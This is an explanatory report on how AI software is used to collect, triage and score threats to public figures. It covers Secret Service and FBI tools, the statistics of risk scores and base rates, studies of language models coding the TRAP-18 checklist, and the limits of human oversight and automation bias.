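# Human oversight and accountability in AI-assisted assessment of threats to public figures

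## How are threats to public figures assessed, and where does AI come in?

Protective intelligence is the work of finding people who might attack a public figure and assessing them in time to stop them or get them help. It is used alongside visible protection such as bodyguards, barriers and metal detectors, and is based on the idea that an attack is less likely if someone identifies the would-be attacker before they get near the target. The Secret Service pioneered the method in the United States. It guards the president, the vice president, former presidents, major candidates and visiting heads of state. *Secret Service* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts 13 other federal bodies with protective duties. Police forces and private security teams do similar work for local officials, executives and celebrities.

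Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence against a particular protectee (the public figure under guard) and deciding what to do about it. Very few people who come to an agency's attention go on to attack, and some attackers never come to anyone's attention beforehand. The volume of reports has grown, and agencies have turned to AI software to collect the material, sort it and in some places score it before the analyst examining the case reads it.

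### Making a threat and posing a threat

Much of what the field believes about attackers comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the Secret Service carried out between 1992 and 1997 with the research institute of the US Justice Department. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) sets out its findings for state and local police. The project covered all 83 people on record as having attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers gathered court, police, social service and mental health records on all of them and interviewed 24. The group accounted for 74 incidents. Presidents were the target in 25 of these, entertainers and sports stars in 14, federal judges in four and business executives in three. All but 16 of the attackers acted alone.

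The researchers had hoped to find common traits among the attackers but found no usable profile. The attackers were aged 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. Almost half had a history of delusional ideas, but those ideas seldom led directly to the attack, and even most of the seriously ill were organised enough to plan one. Motives were usually personal, such as fame, revenge, attention for a grievance, or a wish to be killed by the police. Political hatred of the target was rare. One would-be attacker said that, had he not been in jail at the time, he would have voted for the man he was accused of trying to kill. Many attackers had considered several targets before choosing one.

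The attackers were alike in their behaviour. They had to pick a target, find out where that person would be, get a weapon, study the security and think about escape, and most did several of these things over weeks or months. More than half had been through a major loss or upheaval in the year before the attack.

The study's findings on threats changed practice. None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than one in ten of all 83 people studied had directly threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency of the threat. Yet two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Fein and Vossekuil conclude that making a threat differs from posing one. Most people who make threats never attack, and people who pose a danger often make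 no threat.

This is good evidence about attackers but weaker evidence about people who make threats. The project had no comparison group of people who wrote menacing letters and then did nothing, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that a given letter-writer will attack. Its design also excluded anyone the police stopped early. Fein and Vossekuil warn that a prompt response to threats may have deterred many people, who would then never have entered the sample. Some of the gap between threatening and attacking may therefore exist because investigators took threats seriously. Even with these limits, the findings matter for software that reads messages, because a system tuned to pick out threatening language will find people who make threats but miss a large share of the dangerous people.

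### Structured judgement and warning behaviours

An assessor has to apply general findings like these to one person. Going on instinct is quick, but nobody else can check it. A statistical formula is easy to check but has to be built from a long record of outcomes, and the Secret Service could find only 74 incidents in 48 years. Threat assessors commonly use a method between the two, called structured professional judgement. A trained person rates each factor on a fixed list, then weighs the factors personally instead of using a formula. The list keeps the assessor from forgetting something or seizing on one vivid detail, and the personal weighing leaves room for unusual facts that aren't on the list. However, two competent people can rate the same factors alike and still disagree about the case.

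Among the things an assessor looks for are warning behaviours, patterns that suggest a person may be getting closer to violence. The main ones are:

- Fixation: a preoccupation with a person or cause that keeps growing and crowds out work, friends and family.
- Leakage: telling someone other than the target, in speech, in writing or online, about an intention to do harm.
- Pathway behaviour: researching, planning or preparing an attack, such as buying a weapon or visiting the place where the target will be.

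The 83 cases show why assessors treat leakage and pathway behaviour as more telling than a direct threat. They also show the limits of a checklist, since fixation is common among fans, campaigners and people with a long-running legal dispute, nearly all of whom are harmless. Fein and Vossekuil ask investigators to look beyond the individual to recent events in that person's life, the situation, including whether the people nearby discourage violence or are indifferent to it, and how exposed the target is.

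### One report, from the first call to the closed file

Their guide gives the example of a man who called the police about a woman in his apartment building. A month earlier, he had gone into her apartment to fix her toilet and had seen the walls covered with posters of a film actor. Another tenant later told him the woman had said that she and the actor would both be dead in a week. He called the police when he read that the actor would be at a benefit dinner in the city early the following week. The case predates today's software, but it is reasonably representative of the reports that come in, and it can show which parts of the work people and software would each do now.

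Collection turns the call into a record. Software can transcribe it, draft a summary and search for earlier complaints about the same person. FBI director Kash Patel says the bureau's national tip centre has tools of this sort, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). Agencies also look for material themselves. The Secret Service has had a unit analysing public social media round the clock since 2019, as Biometric Update noted in *New PIA for US Secret Service's use of facial recognition raises questions*. This caller, though, is passing on hearsay, so the most useful step at the collection stage is for a person to get the other tenant's name and find out exactly what the woman said.

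Triage determines which case a person looks at first, and whether anyone looks at a case at all. When a report reaches the Secret Service's Protective Intelligence Division, the first step is to search the agency's own case database, the Protective Threat Management System, according to a columnist in Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*. Nextgov's *Secret Service's New Threat Tracker Underway* (2016) describes the database as holding spoken, written, electronic and nonverbal threats against protectees and letting agents look up the people behind them. Software is good at matching a name against old files, but it is much less useful for an anonymous account with no history. People decide how many cases the staff can open and what counts as urgent. Here, the date of the dinner should put the call at the front of the queue, however the summary is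 worded.

Scoring assigns a number or category to the message or the person. The score is often used for triage, to set the case's place in the queue, but it can also stay on file and influence everyone who reads it later. The people with the most influence over a score are usually absent when it is produced. Months or years earlier, they chose what outcome the software should predict, which past cases it should learn from and how high a score has to be before an analyst sees the case. A score based on wording would probably rise in response to the tenant's remark about death. It might well stay low for another visitor in the same guide, a well-dressed man who came to a governor's office and announced that he would arrest the governor unless they met by the following Thursday. He said nothing violent, but an investigator would still want to know why he believed he could arrest a governor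 and what he meant to do on Thursday.

The analyst's assessment takes up most of the work. Police1's columnist lists searches of criminal and intelligence databases, requests to online providers, and interviews with people around the subject, including doctors and mental health workers. He considers local police the most important source, because they may have met the person before and hold information that no federal database contains. Software can assemble this information, link accounts, build a timeline and summarise a thousand posts, but it cannot visit people to interview them. In the actor's case, the posters point to fixation, and the remark, if the woman made it, is leakage. The call contains nothing about pathway behaviour, so an analyst has to find out whether she has a weapon or has bought a ticket to the dinner, and whether she is planning to kill the actor or herself, or was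 quoting a line from one of his films. Fein and Vossekuil say the job requires investigative skill, corroboration and common sense. Of these, a tidy machine summary most easily displaces corroboration, because hearsay and fact look alike once they are in the same paragraph.

A person such as a supervisor, a police commander or the head of a private team then decides how to respond. The options include no action, an interview, extra guards, a change to the protectee's schedule, a mental health commitment and an arrest. In a recent Illinois case that Police1 describes, Secret Service agents and a county SWAT team arrested a man who had posted a video saying that President Trump should be executed. Local officers help to distinguish a credible threat from drunkenness or a psychiatric crisis. A platform can recommend a response, but in the published accounts of the Secret Service's process, people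 make the decision.

Follow-up lasts as long as the concern does. Staff may keep in touch with the subject, steer him or her towards treatment, watch for a new loss or grievance, and eventually close the file. Software is good at watching, and can raise an alert when an account becomes active again or when a known face or number plate turns up near a protected site. People decide what to watch for and when to stop. Research has found that attackers often considered more than one target, so an alert tied only to the actor's name would miss the woman if her interest moved to someone else.

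### How many cases there are

By late July 2026 the Secret Service had handled 10,000 threat cases that year, 40% more than the year before, according to ABC News's *'Off the charts'* (2026). The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviours and communications in 2025, according to their *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026). That was 58% more than in 2024 (9,474) and almost twice as many as in 2022 (7,501), though the count had fallen by a fifth between 2021 and 2022.

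These are counts of investigations. They can rise because more people make threats, because more people report them, or because an agency monitors more of the internet, and the totals do not show which. The agencies also count different things, so ranking them by these totals makes little sense.

Reports of how these cases end also need careful reading, because they differ. The Star reported in *US Secret Service testing face-scanning app to probe, stop threats* (2026) that Matthew Quinn, the Secret Service's deputy director, said the agency had "intervened nearly 10 times more" with people who may have mental illness. ABC News reported that officials at a briefing a month later spoke of ten times as many mental health committals. The difference matters because an intervention might be a conversation and a phone number, while a committal takes away someone's liberty. If the second account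 is accurate, errors in assessment now lead to committal far more often than they did a year ago.

Ten thousand cases by late July is about 50 a day across the whole agency. People can read that many, though they can't investigate them at leisure. The FBI's general intake is far larger, averaging 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day about every kind of crime and threat, the bureau told The Washington Times (2024). The practical case for automatic sorting is strongest for this kind of high-volume intake, before anyone has decided whether a message is a case.

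### What the Secret Service uses

Chris Kraft, the Secret Service's chief information officer and chief AI officer, has been the main public voice on its plans for AI. In *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*, Graham (2026) reports him saying that AI can help the agency investigate and monitor threats and find "correlations between seemingly disparate information". Earlier in the year, he told Nextgov/FCW in *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency* that careful adoption meant keeping a human in the loop, training the workforce and deploying the tools effectively. He also said it would be a huge win if AI could process the large volume of data and highlight what people should look at.

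Those statements concern what AI could do, not any particular system, but they do describe a division of labour. If software picks out what deserves attention, the human reviewer sees what it picked, and human review is weakest for whatever it left out. Psychologists call one form of this problem automation bias, in which people fail to act because no alert came.

The Secret Service already uses AI tools for licence plate identification, facial recognition and "other threat analysis", according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. The plate tool reads number plates in poor-quality photos and video. Nobody has publicly explained what the "other threat analysis" is.

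Facial recognition is used in at least two forms. The larger is Helix, a Secret Service system that links surveillance video, face matching and licence plate data from cameras around the White House and other protected places. It grew out of an older camera network called Crown CCTV, on which the agency tested facial recognition in 2018, according to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret Service HELIX Surveillance System*. The agency's technology chief told Congress in 2019 that facial recognition might give officers early notice when someone already on file for a threat or an "unusual interest" approached a protected site. The Secret Service dropped the 2018 pilot after six months and deleted the data, according to Biometric Update.

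Helix now does something close to what he described. FedScoop reported in *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* that it matches faces only against people of interest, whom the agency's protective intelligence staff upload by hand. An analyst, rather than the software, therefore decides who is suspicious, but Helix repeats any mistake the analyst makes. It can raise an alert every time a harmless person on the list walks past the White House, and it will miss an attacker whom nobody has assessed. The published privacy assessment does not precisely define a person of interest, and the Secret Service concedes in it that the risk of false matches cannot be fully removed.

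The smaller tool is Sentry, a phone app that compares a scanned face or fingerprint with government databases. The Star reported in June 2026 that 25 uniformed officers in Washington were piloting it, that they usually had to ask for consent, and that they would always combine it with other sources. Biometric Update found in *Secret Service tests mobile FRT app as federal biometric policing expands* that the agency had published no separate privacy assessment for the app at that point. Both tools are used to identify or locate a person and don't show whether that person intends harm.

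### How the FBI scores tips

The fullest public description of scoring in this area comes from the FBI, whose tip line handles threats of all kinds. Its system is called Complaint Lead Value Probability. FedScoop, in *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, pieced together how it works from two versions of the government's AI inventory and heavily redacted emails. The software reads the text of an electronic tip, or the synopsis of a phone call, and calculates the probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life or would lead staff to refer it to a partner agency or draft an entry in Guardian, the bureau's threat-tracking system.

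The score forecasts whether a message is worth pursuing, and the FBI trained the software on the bureau's own data. A high score on a tip about someone who hates a senator means that the tip looks like something the FBI would follow up. It does not estimate how likely the person is to attack the senator.

Official descriptions differ on what happens next. In one version of its inventory, the Department of Justice says that the highest-scoring tips go first in the queue for human review. Under that arrangement, a serious tip with a wrongly low score waits behind trivial ones, which could matter a great deal if the event is the next day, but someone eventually reads it. In the 2023 version that FedScoop quotes, the department adds that there are so many social media posts that only those scoring above a threshold go forward for review, which would mean that nobody reads the rest.

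Senior officials have repeatedly said that a person assesses every tip, including Jacqueline Maguire, who said so at a public event when she was head of the bureau's science and technology branch. Her statement and the 2023 description can both be true if a post that falls below the threshold doesn't count as a "tip", but then the assurance covers less than it appears to.

In one of the emails, sent in September 2019, an FBI computer specialist told colleagues about two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned them not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. The specialist wrote that there would "undoubtedly" be more such cases once the system went live. Redactions hide what was special about the two tips, and the specialist noted that the sample was very small. The emails do not show whether the bureau adopted the workflow as planned, but they establish that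 staff expected the system to miss some dangerous cases and had to choose a threshold knowing this.

There seems to be a third arrangement. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the bureau's cyber division, said in 2024 that language-processing models go over tips after a human has already reviewed and flagged them, according to The Washington Times. Software used this way can only add scrutiny. It might prompt an analyst to recheck something a tired colleague had dismissed, and anything the software missed would not undo the human's review. This is the safest of the three designs, but it saves the least labour.

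FBI director Kash Patel credits AI triage with stopping a planned school massacre in North Carolina, and says that the bureau did not use AI before he arrived. The 2019 emails contradict the second claim, as they describe the algorithms as already "up and running" on FBI servers. The first may be true, but the case does not show what the score contributed, because a human reading the same call might have reacted just as fast. No published figures give the share of serious tips that the system ranks low. FEDagent reported in *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that the FBI listed 50 AI uses for 2025, nine of them high-impact, and had not finished the impact assessments that federal policy requires on matters such as bias and performance. Summarising and transcription tools were classed as low-impact, even though a summary that omits a detail can mislead an analyst as badly as a wrong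 score.

### Private teams, and whether anyone scores people

A private protection team has no national database and few analysts. Kevin Dye, a retired Secret Service supervisor who moved to corporate work, told *The Tech Advance*, from the security association ASIS International, that he went from having hundreds of technicians search records for him to relying on a phone. He tried Dataminr, a service that scans public data such as social media for signs of trouble, but it sent more alerts than his team could digest. He then worked with Samdesk, a Canadian company whose AI detects disruptive events in public data, to get fewer alerts, tied to his client's location. He ended up using Samdesk before trips and Dataminr during them. To choose hotels and restaurants, he consults GeoSure, an app that rates places from 1 (least safe) to 100.

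This is one practitioner's account in a trade magazine, and it describes how convenient the services are. He does not say how often they miss an event or raise a false alarm. The services report on places and incidents, so a GeoSure rating of 80 for a neighbourhood gives no information about a man who has been writing to the client for a year.

None of these published accounts describes software that scores how likely a person is to attack a protectee. The Secret Service's tools identify faces and plates, the FBI's score applies to a tip, and Dye's apps cover events and locations. This is only weak evidence that the Secret Service has no such software, because the agency refuses to discuss its protective methods. 404 Media reported in *The Secret Service Spent $50,000 on OpenAI and Won't Say Why* that the agency would not explain why it bought OpenAI services. In January 2025, the Department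 of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed one AI use for the Secret Service and 27 for the immigration enforcement service. The phrase "other threat analysis" could also cover many different uses.

The federal government openly scores people in other settings. The Bureau of Prisons uses statistical techniques to predict misconduct by newly admitted inmates and assigns them a security level accordingly, as FedScoop found in the Justice Department's inventory. Unlike protective agencies, the bureau can check its predictions against thousands of outcomes within a year or two, because it constantly observes new inmates and can see whether each one breaks the rules. An agency trying to predict attacks on public figures would have few incidents to learn from, only the 74 in the Exceptional Case Study Project and any since, alongside a very large number of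 people who never acted.

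## What can a risk score tell an analyst about one person?

A risk score of 80 beside a person's name may be a probability, a place in a queue or a count of warning signs, and each supports different conclusions about that person.

### Probability, rank and count

A probability is a claim about how often something happens. If software gives each of 100 people a 20% chance of doing something within a year, about 20 of them should do it. Statisticians call software calibrated when its probabilities match how often the events occur. A probability must refer to a specific event and time limit, and the event may not be the one the reader has in mind. The FBI's tip score, for example, is the probability that a tip is worth pursuing.

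A case's rank shows only that it looks more urgent than the cases below it in the same queue. The top case on a quiet day may be trivial, and the fortieth on a bad day may be serious. Software can also rank cases well but misjudge how likely each one is to be serious. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that picks out messages from telehealth patients who may be suicidal, violent or in danger at home. Given one real crisis message and one ordinary message at random, it scored the real one higher about 98% of the time. Yet when it put the chance of a crisis between 10% and 50%, the estimate tended to be too high, so staff could rely on the order of the queue but not on those percentages.

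The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy, lists 18 items for assessing possible lone attackers. Eight are warning behaviours, such as fixation, leakage and pathway behaviour, and ten are longer-standing traits, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder. One warning behaviour is enough to call for active management of the case, while traits alone call for monitoring. The list helps a team decide who needs attention first, and it is not meant to predict who will attack. A count gives every sign equal weight, so having four signs doesn't make a person twice as dangerous as someone with two. Planning an attack and sending a threat each count as one sign, but research on past attackers suggests that planning matters much more.

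A threat score can grade how severe a person's language is or predict whether they will act, and the two are easily confused. *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes a security system at Southern California Edison, an electricity company. A language model reads transcripts of about 10,000 customer calls a day and gives each a threat score from 0 to 100. The scores fall into five bands, and analysts typically read only the top two. The severity rubric is based mostly on wording. "You'll regret this", with no hint of physical harm, is rated Low, and an explicit threat involving a gun or bomb is rated Very High. A score of 85 is therefore a grade for language, not an 85% chance of violence. But the rubric also describes repeated serious threats as "suggesting high likelihood of action", which is a prediction about what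 the caller will do.

Two scores on the same scale may not be comparable. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, had three criminologists and three language models rate the same ten invented offenders from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. In cybersecurity, a fairly distant field, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found the opposite gap, with five models averaging 1.94 and human experts 3.60. An agency therefore cannot assume that a 3 from its current model means the same as a 3 from an analyst or a replacement model.

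### A hypothetical base-rate calculation

If a score does forecast attacks, how much an analyst can learn from it about one person depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that would end in an attack. The figures in this example are invented because nobody knows the true ones.

A hypothetical agency has case files on 10,000 people, 10 of whom would attack if nobody stepped in, so the base rate is 0.1%. The agency's tool flags 90% of the people who would attack and clears 95% of those who would not.

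- Of the 10 dangerous people, the tool flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 9,990 others, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 500.
- It flags about 509 people in all, of whom 9 are dangerous. That is 1.8%.

Many people would expect a figure closer to 90%. But the 90% is the chance of a flag given that a person is dangerous, and the analyst needs the chance that a person is dangerous given a flag. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous people flagged and *f* the share of harmless people flagged, then:

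chance that a flagged person is dangerous = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here the share of flagged people who are dangerous is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%. The harmless group is so much larger that even a small error rate within it produces far more flags than the dangerous group can.

The flag still raises the estimated chance that a person is dangerous from 0.1% to 1.8%, and for the roughly 9,500 people without a flag the chance falls to about 0.01%. That is a good reason to read the flagged files first, but it hardly justifies detaining anyone, because about 55 of every 56 flagged people would never have attacked.

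The calculation also shows how much an investigation can add. A flagged person starts with odds of about 1 to 56 of being an attacker. Suppose an analyst learns that he has bought a ticket to the protectee's next event and has just acquired a gun. If this combination is 50 times as common among attackers as among other flagged people (another invented figure), the odds become 50 to 56, or a chance of about 47%. This estimate is valid only if the score did not already include the new information. For example, if the software based a man's score on his obsessive posts, an analyst who reads the same posts and raises the estimate because of them has counted them twice.

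The invented tool is probably more accurate than real ones. *The Contextual Imperative*, a January 2026 preprint on language models in forensic risk assessment, calculates that when 5% of people would be violent, fewer than 30% of the flags from even high-performing models are correct. At that base rate, which is 50 times the one in the example, almost half of the invented tool's flags would be correct.

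### Moving the threshold

Most tools produce a range of scores, and someone sets the threshold at which a score raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the people who are dangerous but also raises more false alarms. The table continues the hypothetical example with plausible settings for the same tool.

| Threshold | Dangerous people flagged | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
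|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| High | 7 of 10 | 3 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 4 of 10 | 6 | 10 | 29% |

None of the settings in the table works well. Even at the strictest one, the agency misses most of the attackers, and most of the people it flags are harmless. Better software would improve the results at every setting, but the agency would still have to choose between missing more attackers and flagging more harmless people.

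The right threshold depends on what a flag leads to. *The Contextual Imperative* uses decision curve analysis, which weighs the harm of acting needlessly against the benefit of preventing violence. In its simplest form, the method supports acting when the chance of danger exceeds C / (B + C), where C is the harm of acting against a harmless person and B is the benefit of acting against a dangerous one. If preventing an attack is worth 1,000 needless file reviews, an analyst should read any file with a chance above 0.1%. If it is worth ten wrongful detentions, the threshold for detention is about 9%, far above the 1.8% chance that a flag implies. People will dispute those ratios, which are moral judgements that software can't settle. But an agency that uses one threshold for both reading files and detaining people has almost certainly set it wrongly for one of them.

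### Why these scores are hard to check

Attacks on public figures are so rare that testing a risk score by scoring people and waiting to see who attacks would take decades. Even if an agency eventually observed ten attacks and its tool had flagged nine of the attackers, the true share of attackers the tool catches could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Police forces that score domestic abuse cases, as Spain's do with a system called VioGén, see enough repeat violence to run this kind of test.

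Once an agency intervenes, analysts can't observe what the person would have done otherwise. If agents interview a flagged man, get him into treatment and nothing follows, the record doesn't show whether he was a false alarm or the agents prevented an attack. If both the tool and the interventions were perfect, every flagged case would look like a false alarm. Missed cases are fully visible because nobody intervened. Leaving a random sample of high-scoring people alone would solve this problem, but no protective agency could do that.

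A related problem is that the software's training data cover only people whom somebody reported or the police chose to investigate. If officers have paid more attention to one religious group, or to people with psychiatric records, the software may learn to recognise those people rather than dangerous ones. High scores then bring more investigation, which creates more records about the same people. Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk assessment*, cite evidence that existing risk instruments are less valid when the people assessed are more ethnically mixed. Many people who write strange letters to a senator are neither offenders nor forensic psychiatric patients, but Lee and colleagues add that most research on these instruments has studied those two groups.

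Software trained on past cases may learn from labels that are only someone's guess about whether a threat was real. K-12 Dive, a news outlet covering schools, reported on a study of school shooting threats in which it was hard to tell, in 40% of cases, whether the threat was real or a joke.

Published accuracy also depends on which harmless cases the developers choose for the test. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the crisis-message system on two sets of messages. On the first, it correctly cleared only 12% of the messages that were not crises. On the second, a month of live traffic, the same model cleared 97% of the non-crisis messages that had passed an initial keyword filter. The harmless messages in the first set came from the week before a real crisis, when patients' ordinary messages also tend to sound distressed. The second set included many routine messages, such as ones thanking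 staff for arranging an appointment. A protective agency's caseload is more like the first set, because the analyst has to tell a would-be attacker from hundreds of other angry or fixated people. Telling a would-be attacker from a random member of the public is fairly easy, and a vendor's figures may come from that task.

### Testing ChatGPT on a structured list

Because outcomes are so scarce, researchers often test whether software gives the same ratings as experts, which is easier. In the study closest to protective work, *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping, Kupper and Meloy (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, code a real, anonymised case on the TRAP-18. They compared the result with the codings of two trained experts, a forensic psychologist and a linguist.

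The subject was a man in his sixties with a history of psychosis who was furious at a court's delay in ruling on his divorce. Over a few days in 2022 he emailed threats to bomb the courthouse, the state capitol, the mayor's office and every Ivy League university, among other places. He had no weapons and had not approached any of the targets. The FBI interviewed him and arrested him two weeks later, and he was convicted at trial.

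ChatGPT-4o could describe the TRAP-18 without reference material but got its items wrong, so the researchers gave it a 2,430-word teaching guide and then a 2,850-word account of the case. They told it to mark each item present, absent or unknown, to cite its evidence, and to choose "absent" where the evidence was unclear. It finished in under two minutes, while the experts took 3 hours and 2.5 hours. The comparison excludes the time people spent writing the guide and condensing the man's records into a few pages. In a real case, getting those records is most of the work.

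The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of items on which two raters agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two experts agreed on eight of the ten background traits. Each had marked four traits present and six absent, so the expected agreement by chance was 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58, which by convention counts as moderate.

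| Comparison | Kappa, 8 warning behaviours | Kappa, 10 background traits |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Psychologist and ChatGPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.62 (0.48 after one item was reworded) |
| Linguist and ChatGPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.23 (0.31 after rewording) |
| Five repeat runs of ChatGPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The experts and the model agreed on all eight warning behaviours, marking fixation, leakage and a direct threat as present and the other five as absent. With so few items, one disagreement would have lowered kappa from 1 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

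Results were worse for the traits, partly because of the list itself. One item is "failure to affiliate" with an extremist group, which means the person tried to join one and failed. ChatGPT-4o marked it present because there was no sign that the man had joined any group. The researchers changed the wording to "rejection by" such a group, and the model then got the item right. But it also changed its answers on two other traits, and its agreement with the psychologist fell. The experts had trouble too. One thought the man's four marriages showed a failure to form lasting relationships, and the other took them as evidence against it.

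The researchers gave the model the same case five times, at the setting meant to make its answers most consistent. Three of the five runs each differed from the experts on one warning behaviour. One didn't find fixation, one added identification with attackers or a warrior role, and one added last-resort behaviour, the belief that violence is the only option left. The model therefore found two, three or four warning behaviours in the same man, depending on the run. His priority would not have changed, since every run found leakage and a direct threat, and one warning behaviour is enough for active management. But a borderline case with a single warning behaviour could easily have moved between categories.

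The study covers only one case, an easy one because the man had put his threats in writing. The case also fits the TRAP-18 poorly, because the instrument is for people driven by an ideology and the researchers acknowledge that he was not. Meloy owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it, and Acklin, who conceived the project, was also the psychologist whose ratings served as the standard. None of this makes the codings wrong, and the researchers published the coding for each item with the model's reasons. The study shows that a model can fill in a form much as an expert would, but it does not test whether the completed form predicts violence. Acklin and colleagues leave that to later research.

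Published tests use models that are well behind the current ones. Farber's paper appeared in November 2025 but used models from September 2024. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, a follow-up to the TRAP-18 study published in the proceedings of the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes a prototype that runs the list through several models. The paper reports high consistency with human raters on the warning behaviours. Current models are much more capable than ChatGPT-4o and may well misread fewer items.

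The prototype also estimates a probability, and a better model alone would not make that estimate reliable. Turning warning signs into a probability requires a base rate for attacks and how much more common each sign is among attackers than among everyone else. The research on past attackers had no comparison group, so a model has to get each sign's frequency among non-attackers from another source, and the resulting percentage will look more precise than the evidence behind it.

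### The case for automated scoring

The strongest evidence for automation concerns speed. Before the telehealth company introduced its crisis-message system, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response. In October 2022, the daily median wait before a specialist looked at a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes. Comparing an average with medians exaggerates the gain somewhat, and there was no control group, but these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain such a large change. The software was simple even for its time, a keyword filter followed by a standard statistical model.

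The system also handled rare events better than the hypothetical tool did. Only 0.55% of messages were real crises, yet it caught about 97% of them, and two-thirds of its flags were correct. Its task was much easier than forecasting what a silent person will do next month, because patients in crisis often say so and the software only had to recognise what was in the message. It still missed some crises, including messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the keyword list. People continued to read the messages it did not flag, so a miss delayed the response but did not prevent it.

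A related argument for risk scores is the volume of material. Nobody at Southern California Edison could read 10,000 transcripts a day, so without a score most calls would realistically go unread. Presto reports that the system was about 93% accurate in a manual check of sampled calls. But if fewer than 7% of the calls were threatening, software that labeled every call harmless would do at least as well. The paper's more detailed agreement figures are simulated. Lee and colleagues see a similar advantage in psychiatry, where software could work through a long health record that a clinician has no time to read in full.

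Language models can also be more consistent than human assessors. Farber measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is similar to kappa but used for numerical ratings, and found 0.79 among the three models and 0.56 among the criminologists. Riedman, in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, summarises a dissertation in which six language models rated the same six fictional school threats that 245 police officers had rated earlier. The models' average severity ratings were within a point of the officers', and they varied less. It is unfair if how seriously a school takes a threat depends on which officer answers the phone, and software can reduce that unfairness. Riedman goes further, suggesting that a model could be the only assessor in rural schools that have no trained staff.

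The evidence is too weak to support that last step. The threats were fictional, so there were no outcomes to predict, and a model that matches the average officer may simply repeat that officer's mistakes. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they share a bias. Farber's models mentioned prior violence far more often than the criminologists did and gave less weight to recent improvement. In one case, a criminologist noted that the person's impulse control had improved over six months, while Claude, Anthropic's model, cited the recurring history of violence. Farber allows that the humans may have been too optimistic, but the offenders were invented, so there is no way to check who was right.

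### The case for structured judgement

Much of what matters in a case is not in the text that software reads. Southern California Edison's rubric would put the bomb-threat emails in its top band, because they were repeated and involved explosives. FBI agents talked to the man for 45 minutes and agreed that he was not going to hurt anyone and did not have the means. They reached this view by asking him what he wanted (attention for his story) and whether he could make a bomb. Because he was arrested, their judgement was never tested, but they had relevant facts that they could not have got from the emails.

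The rarity of attacks strengthens the argument, since there are too few past cases to build a reliable formula. A trained assessor can still reason about a situation with little precedent, such as that of a tenant who reportedly said that she and a film actor would both soon be dead. An article on language models in counterterrorism in CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that the models remain of limited use and can be confidently wrong. Such errors are more likely in unusual cases with few precedents.

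Structured judgement also has a weak record. Lee and colleagues note that correlations between risk estimates and later violence rarely exceed 0.40, so the estimates rarely account for more than about a sixth of the variation in who becomes violent. The instruments they discuss include the HCR-20, the structured list that Farber used. Trained people can also disagree. Acklin and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Meloy's team in which TRAP-18 raters agreed closely, with an average kappa of about 0.9, but also a 2023 study by Vargen and Challacombe in which reliability ranged from 0.20 to 0.63.

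Experts disagree most about the cases where help would be most useful. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, clinicians rated the suicide risk of invented patients. Their agreement (kappa) was 1.0 on the entries they felt sure about and 0.12, barely better than chance, on those they felt unsure about. A combination of language models matched the clinicians' consensus on 66% of entries, against 30% expected by chance. But the clinicians had hardly any consensus on the hardest entries, so a model's agreement with experts is a poor test of whether it can help with those entries.

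Which approach is better depends largely on why the experts disagree. If their disagreements are mostly noise, a consistent score should do better on average, but if they reflect real differences in what each expert noticed, averaging them away loses information. Only data on outcomes could settle this, and attacks on public figures are very rare. The evidence for software is strongest for choosing the order in which people read cases, where a mistake only causes a delay as long as someone eventually reads the rest. There is much less evidence for using a score to decide what happens to the person, because that decision depends on facts that someone still has to find out.

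## How strong is automation bias in security tasks?

A score that only sets the reading order can still change what the reader concludes. Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Occasional mistakes from following a good tool don't count as automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting automated advice that is correct.

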